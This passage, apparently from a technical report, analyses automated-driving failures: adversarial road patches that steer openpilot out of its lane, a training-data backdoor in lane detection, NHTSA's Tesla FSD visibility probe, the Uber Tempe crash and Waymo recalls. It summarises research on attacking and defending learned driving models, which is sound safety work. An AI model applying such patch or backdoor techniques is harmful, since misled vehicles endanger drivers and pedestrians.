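| 80 recorded scenarios | Real roads, with the patch added digitally | A car simulated with the bicycle model | 97.5–100% success |
| Driving simulator | Simulated road and patch | A simulated car | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
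| Printed road at 1:12 scale | A real printed patch | Nothing; the camera stood still | Steering command of 24.5° left, against 0.9° right without the patch |
| Toyota Camry at 45 km/h | No patch; the group fed in false lane estimates from the simulator | A real car | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in 0 of 10 without the attack |

The group never drove a real car over a real patch, because they had no private test site and openpilot would not engage below 45 km/h. The scale-model test showed that the pattern still works when printed and under different lighting, and the Camry test showed that false lane estimates can cause a collision. It is reasonable to infer that a printed patch would cause a real car to crash at highway speed, but the experiments did not test this directly.

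In the Camry runs, the lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane estimate as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency braking never activated.

The comparison with driver reaction time needs some care because the 2.5-second figure comes from a California drivers' handbook and describes braking, not taking over the steering wheel. Sato and colleagues think drivers who rely on automation would be slower, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. Huang had 5.9 seconds, which would have been enough for an alert driver. Hardly any driver would have time to respond to a car pushed out of its lane in 0.9 seconds, unless the patch itself made them suspicious. In a survey of 100 people shown still images of the approach,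 even the most conspicuous patch led fewer than a quarter to say they would take over before it took effect.

### Why a wrong estimate has to persist

Because openpilot estimated the lane 20 times a second and limited steering changes to 1.25 degrees per image, a single misread image could barely move the car. Sato and colleagues calculate that one wrong estimate, however extreme, can move a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next image arrives. If the next estimate is correct, the controller starts to steer back.

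If every image misleads the network in the same direction, the limit only slows the turn. The wheel angle then keeps growing, whereas the earlier drift formula assumed a constant error. Let the front wheels turn at r radians per second. At time t their angle is rt, so the bicycle model gives a sideways acceleration of v²rt/L. Adding this up over T seconds to get sideways speed, and again to get distance, gives

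drift = v²rT³ / 6L

Doubling the time now multiplies the drift by eight. Suppose the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels and the wheelbase is 2.7 metres. Then openpilot's limit of 25 degrees a second at the steering wheel makes r about 0.029. At 29 m/s (65 mph), the formula predicts a drift of 0.735 metres in about 0.8 seconds. The simulated highway car took 0.97 seconds at the same speed. The formula's time is a little too short, partly because sideways acceleration reaches about 7 m/s² by the end, outside the range where the bicycle model is reliable.

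A successful patch therefore has to keep misleading the network as the car turns and its view of the road changes. The group used the bicycle model to predict these changes when optimising the patch. When they instead optimised a patch for one image with random shifts in viewpoint, it succeeded in at most half of the scenarios, compared with all of them for the full method with a patch of the same size.

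This is why a high error rate on individual images does not show that an attack is dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracked objects and planned over time. But tracking and averaging help mainly with errors that come and go. The network in openpilot already used information from earlier images to steady its estimates. In Mountain View, the misleading lines were painted on the road, so they appeared in every new image.

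### Would a physics-based steering law have helped?

openpilot already had one. It computed its steering with model predictive control, which, like the planner of Polack and colleagues, compares the predicted results of different commands, here by how closely they follow a desired path. Under attack, the desired path itself bent out of the lane, and the controller followed it. The damped-spring controller described earlier would have done the same. Nothing in the Mountain View timeline suggests that Autosteer had trouble following the lines it had chosen, so a better steering law would probably not have saved Huang.

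A model of the road could have been more useful than a model of the car. The edges of a gore spread apart, so a rule that lanes keep a roughly constant width might have rejected them as lane lines. Such a rule would be weaker against a patch that bends both lane lines together, because real roads also curve. Templeton suggests a detailed map, which would have shown that Huang's lane continued straight and that a concrete barrier stood at the end of the gore. Road crews repaint lines, so a car cannot follow a map blindly, but it could at least drive more cautiously when the map and the lines don't match. Sato and colleagues also favour maps over lidar for ordinary cars because of cost, but warn that errors in the car's estimated position would cause false alarms.

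The map must come from a source other than the camera it is used to check. Some newer systems build a map as they drive, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a low-cost physical attack on these maps that uses subtle interference at the roadside.

### Filters, brakes and drivers as defences

Cleaning up the camera image is the cheapest defence, since it needs no new sensor. Sato and colleagues tried five methods, including compression, blurring and added noise. Some settings stopped many attacks, but they also made the car leave its lane on clean roads. At settings that left normal driving unharmed, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a filter designed for patches, which smooths areas of unusually sharp contrast. The patches were meant to steer a car along a route the attacker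 chose. After filtering, the patch still stood out from its background by a factor of ten on the measure that the filter uses. In four runs that counted as failed attacks, the car had completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it. A more powerful filter takes about 200 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for driving.

Other safeguards try to limit the harm from a wrong lane estimate rather than correct it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested several on a newer version of openpilot in simulation. They altered the network's output by amounts taken from earlier attack studies instead of placing patches on the simulated road, and noted that only some patches produce errors that lead to unsafe driving. Their results therefore show how well the safeguards work once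 an attack has succeeded, but not how often attacks would succeed.

Without safeguards, every simulated steering attack ended with the car out of its lane or in a side collision. A simulated driver who reacted in 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of these accidents. Adding a check that each command lay within a permitted range did not help (46%), presumably because a series of permitted commands can still take a car out of its lane. The best combination, which also included emergency braking with an independent sensor, prevented 53%. Faster reactions helped more than these added safeguards. A driver who responded within one second prevented 78%, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

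Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When the attack falsified both the steering and the distance to the car ahead, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and the command check lowered that to about 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the priority they gave the brakes, which overrode the driver even when the car needed steering.

### Attempts on newer systems

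Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test road patches against four end-to-end planners. On one recording, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while patches with random textures left collision rates unchanged, so an odd-looking road surface was not enough to cause a crash. Across all the recordings, one planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its score. *Off the Rails* attributes the small loss to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, because the same planner did much worse when the attack could alter the camera image directly.

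*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested a broader kind of attack than road patches, in closed loop, on Alpamayo, a driving model that also produces written reasoning. Attacks on the model's planned path succeeded 72% of the time against the first version and 48% against version 1.5. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), the attacker tampers with the training data so that ordinary traffic cones later trigger a false lane estimate. On 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, the attack worked 57% of the time, less often than in simulation. The test scored single images, so it does not show whether the errors would last long enough to change a car's path.

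There is less evidence about closed commercial systems. Sato and colleagues describe earlier work in which the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on a stretch of road without lane lines. When Sato and colleagues drew false lines on roads that had real ones, openpilot left its lane in 54% of scenarios with the longest markings and only 2.5% with the shortest, which were still more than twice as long as Tencent's. They could not test their patches on Tesla's or General Motors' software because neither is open source. A patch made for the lane-detection network in one version of openpilot worked on another version's network only 63% of the time, so success against openpilot is weak evidence about how often the same patch would mislead another manufacturer's car.

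## Crashes in glare, fog and dust: the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Glare, fog and dust deprive a camera of information, whereas a misleading road patch gives it wrong information. The most dangerous loss is the distance to whatever is ahead, because the braking rule depends on it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and has since relied on cameras for that distance. The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) detects when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

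### Distance from a single camera

A camera records the direction of each point in a scene but not how far away it is. One way to recover the distance is to look at something of known size. In an idealised pinhole camera, a car of width W at distance Z produces an image w pixels wide, and similar triangles give

Z = fW / w

where f is the focal length, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 80 metres away is only 22.5 pixels wide in the image. Differentiating the formula shows how a small error in w affects the distance:

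error in Z ≈ (Z² / fW) × error in w

An error of one pixel at 80 metres therefore changes the estimated distance by 6,400 / 1,800, or about 3.6 metres. The same error changes it by 0.9 metres at 40 metres and by about 14 metres at 160 metres. A wrong assumption about the car's width adds another error. If the car is 10% wider than assumed, the estimated distance is about 10% too short.

Closing speed is even harder to estimate. When a camera is 80 metres from a stationary car and approaching at 30 m/s, the car's image widens by about 8 pixels a second. At ten images a second, that is less than one pixel between images, so the software needs several images to tell a stopped car from a moving one.

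This calculation is an illustration, not Tesla's method. A trained network can combine many cues over successive images, such as the point where a car's tyres meet the road, though the error in that cue also grows with the square of distance. Radar and lidar time a reflected signal, so their errors do not grow this way. Radar can also measure closing speed directly from the change in the signal's frequency.

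An error of 3.6 metres at 80 metres is usually tolerable, because a car at 30 m/s covers 3.6 metres in 0.12 seconds. Detecting a vehicle one second late matters far more, because the car travels 30 metres in that time. Glare and fog can cause such a delay by hiding the edges that the software would measure.

### The investigation so far

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and, unlike the NTSB, can seek recalls. Its standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving features. On 17 October 2024, it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Full Self-Driving (FSD) after finding four such reports from Tesla. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), all four cars crashed after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. FSD is a partial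 automation system, so the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over.

One of the four crashes killed a pedestrian, 71-year-old Johna Story, on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. According to the state police account in an Associated Press report carried by KQED, two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, and a Toyota 4Runner had stopped so that two people could help direct traffic, when a Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and Story. Sun glare had impaired drivers' vision in the earlier collision too, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. Tesla settled the family's lawsuit on undisclosed terms, so there will be no verdict on the cause.

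On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that can lead it to seek a recall. The count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and the investigation now covered about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also narrows the alleged defect. In 2024 the agency was concerned with how FSD reacted to poor visibility in general, but it now focused on the degradation detection system, the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021.

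In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses but did not say how many. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. The company's own analysis concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original detector and the updated one.

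The count of nine is probably a minimum. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. In a separate audit, described in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency is examining numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate for fog or glare without the distance FSD had driven in those conditions. NHTSA has requested Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility.

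The mileage request was one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. Another concerned "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for the related test records, technical reports and internal messages, and for an explanation of how the document related to any design changes.

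Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open and there had been no recall.

### Which software was driving

The fatal crash happened before Tesla released the end-to-end version 12 to customers in 2024, so end-to-end learning did not cause it. Like the Mountain View crash, it may still be evidence about learned perception.

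The software involved in the other eight crashes is harder to identify because NHTSA's summaries give a date only for the fatal crash. Seven of the nine crashes have public report numbers, and four of those numbers are lower than the fatal crash's. If NHTSA assigns the numbers in order, Tesla filed those four reports by late June 2024, so the crashes could have involved either generation of software. The two higher numbers probably belong to later reports, but those crashes could still have happened early, since the fatal crash was reported seven months after it happened.

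In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which FSD version each car was running when it crashed, with an answer due in September. Unless Tesla's answer shows that the cars were running version 12 or later, the crashes are weak evidence against end-to-end systems. NHTSA's description of the alleged defect doesn't depend on the version.

### Camera, perception or self-diagnosis

A car may fail to respond to a vehicle in fog because of a fault in the sensor, the network that interprets the sensor's data, or the software that judges whether the data are good enough, and each fault would need a different repair.

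| Possible fault | What goes wrong | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera data contain too little trace of the vehicle | Nobody can find the vehicle in the raw data, even with better software |
| Learned perception | The vehicle is present in the data, but the network misses it or loses track of it | Another network, or a retrained one, finds it in the same data |
| Degradation detection | The system cannot see far enough and does not notice, or warns too late | Logs show how long after visibility fell the alert came |

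In fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance, which limits what a camera can detect. One common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 80 metres away keeps about 9% of its contrast, and a sensitive camera and a well-trained network might still find it. At 160 metres less than 1% remains, which random variation in the camera's readings can easily hide, and more training cannot restore a signal that the camera did not record.

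NHTSA's published findings are clearest about degradation detection, because they include late and missing alerts. They also include cases where FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it, which could come from either a sensing fault or a perception fault. Bloomberg published footage from the Tesla in the fatal crash, and Axios (2025) says it illustrates the risk that sun or dust can blind FSD. Even if the footage looks washed out to a viewer, it doesn't establish which fault occurred, because the original camera readings may have held more detail.

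NHTSA has asked for data that could help separate the causes, starting with the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked how two versions of the detector, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, were trained, including how many of the training examples contained fog, glare or dust. These requests suggest that the detector is a trained classifier. If so, it is also vulnerable to distribution shift, and may fail to recognise kinds of bad visibility that were rare in its training data.

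Poor visibility itself must trigger the warning, because waiting until the cameras detect an obstacle can leave the driver too little time to stop. With the 2.5-second reaction time used in the road-patch experiments, a driver at 30 m/s travels 75 metres before braking and another 56 while braking hard, or 131 metres in total. If the cameras can see only 60 metres, a warning triggered by an obstacle comes too late.

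The car could also slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. Let s be that distance, t the delay before braking and b the deceleration. Then the speed v must satisfy

vt + v² / 2b ≤ s

With s at 60 metres and b at 8 m/s², a car that starts braking after half a second can travel at up to about 27 m/s (98 km/h). If it depends on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to start braking, the limit is about 17 m/s (61 km/h). A controller could apply this rule in every cycle, much like the braking monitor described earlier, but it would need a reliable estimate of s, which is a form of degradation detection. If the system estimates s at 150 metres when it is actually 60, it will choose a dangerous speed even though it follows the rule.

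The driver also has to notice and understand the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and what tests it did of their effect. It is also asking about Tesla's public statements, including a claim that supervised FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

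### Braking for nothing

Software that brakes for every possible obstacle would miss fewer vehicles, but it would also brake for shadows. NHTSA investigated such unnecessary braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD complained of "phantom braking", their term for sudden braking on an empty road. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. Many incidents happened on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

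NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced the closure on 2 July, the date of its letter about "Radar Saves Us".

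A simple model shows why the two errors are linked. Suppose the software scores each thing it detects by how much it resembles a vehicle, and brakes when the score passes a threshold. The scores of real vehicles form one bell curve and those of harmless shadows form another. Suppose also that in clear weather their averages are four standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them then misses 2.3% of the vehicles and brakes for 2.3% of the shadows.

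If glare reduces the gap to two standard deviations, a car using the halfway threshold misses 16% of vehicles and brakes for 16% of shadows. Lowering the threshold until the car again misses only 2.3% of vehicles makes it brake for half of the shadows. These figures are invented, but in general, moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires more information, from a better sensor or a better network.

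Misses are usually far more dangerous than false alarms, which favours a low threshold. But a car meets many more shadows than stationary vehicles, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce frequent braking. This risks rear-end collisions and gives drivers practice in pressing the accelerator when the car brakes, which is the wrong response when the obstacle is real. Alerts from a degradation detector have the same problem, because drivers may learn to ignore a warning that appears whenever the sun is low.

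NHTSA has asked Tesla which changes since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes also affected how often the system missed real objects. The drop in complaints after 2022 could be due to better perception, a higher threshold for braking, or both. No public evidence shows that the changes contributed to the nine crashes.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar with two arguments. One is that people drive with their eyes, so a car with cameras and a good enough network should be able to drive too. He made the other in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, writing that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

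The noise argument is plausible for older radars, which measure distance well but direction poorly, so a bridge or an overhead sign can look like a vehicle stopped in the lane. Suppose that in glare a camera system misses one vehicle in five, a radar misses one in ten, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only one vehicle in fifty, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect something, false alarms become rarer, but it misses 28% of vehicles. Software that adjusts its reliance on each sensor to the conditions can do better than either rule, but this again requires detecting when the cameras are degraded.

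The phantom-braking case gives the noise argument little support. Complaints began to rise in November 2021, a few months after Tesla started removing radar, and NHTSA reports that some of Tesla's field data matched the move to cameras alone. The evidence is limited, because complaints also rose around recalls and news coverage, and the investigation covered only two model years. Still, if radar had been a major source of false braking, removing it should have reduced the problem.

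Musk has also accepted part of the case for radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages to the site's editor, Fred Lambert, in which Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision, and that ordinary radar made the system less safe. Lambert replied that high-resolution radars were already available. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

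Lambert thinks "Radar Saves Us" almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the document is not public, and it could instead compare the sensors in general or describe a few cases in which radar helped. If it shows that Tesla knew of this weakness in cameras, it would matter greatly for a recall, but NHTSA would still have to establish what caused each crash.

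The comparison with human eyesight is also weaker in these conditions than in clear air. People crash in glare and fog too, as they apparently did on the Arizona highway just before the Tesla arrived, so some of these crashes would still happen if the system only matched human vision. Glare has little effect on radar, and fog and dust weaken its signal much less than they weaken light. However, additional sensors do not guarantee safety. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had both radar and lidar.

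NHTSA reports that on an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described its technical response to glare, which it calls direct photon counting, as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The term seems to mean that the network receives the camera sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a picture processed for human viewing. Such processing compresses the range of brightness and can erase faint differences, so raw readings could reveal a vehicle where the processed image looks almost white.

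This would help only if the sensor recorded those differences. Once a pixel reaches its maximum reading, more light doesn't change it, so a vehicle in front of the sun may not show up in that part of the image. Raw readings also cannot restore contrast lost in dense fog or dust. Tesla says it has also changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. NHTSA has asked which cars and software versions use photon counting, and whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

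## An engineered system that failed: Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, detected her in time to stop. Its radar first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The car's software was modular, with explicit rules for how each stage used the previous stage's results. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the crash through those stages.

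Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit, multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel.

### The last six seconds

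The perception stage labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually determined the object's goal, meaning where an object of that type would normally go. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along it. The prediction stage estimated the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions). If that path crossed the car's, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

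| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None; the car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary | None |
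| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez takes the wheel |
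| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane. The plan to pass her on the right would have moved the car in the direction she was walking. The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn.

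### How the prediction went wrong

Whenever the label changed, the prediction stage treated Herzberg as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this rule. A plausible reason is that a changed label can mean the software has mixed up two objects, in which case the old positions belong to something else.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path, which is reasonable for a traffic cone or a rubbish bin. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but that can't be the whole explanation if the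 software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks.

The software had other faults besides discarding the history. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, it labelled her "other" throughout and so assumed she was stationary. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it labelled her "bicycle" throughout, and even with about a second of history it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes apparently outweighed her measured movement, so keeping the history through every change of label might not have been enough.

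### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a step called action suppression. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over. But the system did not alert the driver when the pause began.

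If the danger remained after the pause, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If braking had started at that moment, with no delay in the brakes themselves, the results would have been roughly as follows:

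| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg's position |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 63 km/h |
| Uber's limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³, without the pause | 56 km/h |
| The same maximum braking, with jerk up to 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h |
| Full braking at 9 m/s² immediately | 0 (stops about 1.5 metres short) |

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

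The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber later solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing on rules of priority with Volvo.

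Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the car's emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified its pedestrian braking only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have activated. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. At the speed of the crash, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

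### Would a physics-based rule have prevented the crash?

Much of Uber's software was concerned with what Herzberg was. A simpler rule would brake whenever something with mass was moving into the car's path, whatever it was. Let y be the object's sideways distance from the car's lane, u its sideways speed towards the lane, and w the width of the lane. If the object keeps moving at the same speed, it will be in the lane from time y/u until (y + w)/u. A car at distance d and speed v arrives after d/v seconds, so the two are in conflict if

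y/u ≤ d/v ≤ (y + w)/u

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. The lanes were 4.1 metres wide, and she reached the car's lane about 2.4 seconds later, so her sideways speed was roughly 1.7 m/s. From this, the rule predicts that she will be in the car's lane from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds later and that the car will reach her path after 3.7 seconds. Stopping in 74 metres takes a deceleration of v²/2d, or 2.7 m/s². This is moderate braking, well below Uber's emergency threshold, so action suppression would not have applied.

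The rule would therefore very probably have prevented the crash if it had a good value for u. Radar measures closing speed, which would have revealed little about Herzberg's walking because she was moving across the car's path. The software had to calculate her sideways speed by comparing her positions over time. If each position has a random error of 10 centimetres, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed error of about 1.4 m/s, nearly as large as her actual speed. Positions a full second apart reduce the error to 0.14 m/s. The rule therefore needs about a second of tracking that continues when the label changes. Lidar detected her from 5.2 seconds before impact, so the necessary positions were available, but Uber's software did not use them.

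The car also cannot easily establish that an object is "something with mass", because none of its sensors measures mass. Lidar detects people, but it can also detect a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam. And a person walking towards a kerb at 1.7 m/s can stop within a step, so a rule that assumes constant speed would brake for many people who were about to wait. Uber's goals were meant to avoid this kind of false alarm. Herzberg was an easier case than someone on a pavement, because she was already in the road when the radar detected her.

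### Finding the fault at an interface

Because the stages were separate, the car's logs recorded when each label, predicted path and plan was produced. Investigators could establish that the sensors had worked, that perception kept changing the pedestrian's label, and that prediction discarded her tracking history each time the label changed. By contrast, NHTSA's published findings on Tesla do not separate sensing faults from perception faults.

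Uber could also change each rule separately. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, the software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even if that could only make a collision less severe. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. That version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because it labelled her correctly, the simulation provides little evidence of how the new prediction rules would handle an object whose label kept changing. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

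Explicit rules can be inspected before a crash as well as after one. Uber's safety drivers regularly encountered people crossing the street outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A reviewer who compared the software's list of goals with the drivers' experience could have noticed that the list had no goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

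### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

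The NTSB said that other contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, even though the company had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

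In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB named Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. He argues that 72 routine trips around the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable. The NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Boredom does not excuse streaming a television show, which broke company rules. But Uber had removed other protections and designed the system to rely mainly on the driver in an emergency, so her inattention was a foreseeable failure of the whole system.

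### Recalls of Waymo's software

Waymo trains its driving system as a whole but keeps explicit intermediate outputs, so some of its faults can also be traced to a particular stage. In its recall filings, Waymo itself describes faults at several stages, but it does not specify which behaviours were hand-written and which were learned.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes classified the car as being in the way and moved it off. The fault came from the interaction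 between the new predictions and the existing feature. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but it may not have solved the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked on 6 November 2026, and that most of the reported incidents occurred after the correction. The later incidents could have a different cause, in which case Waymo's diagnosis was correct but incomplete.

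Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 over a fault in how they responded to a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down, and drove in anyway. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to exclude places and weather where such flooding was likely.

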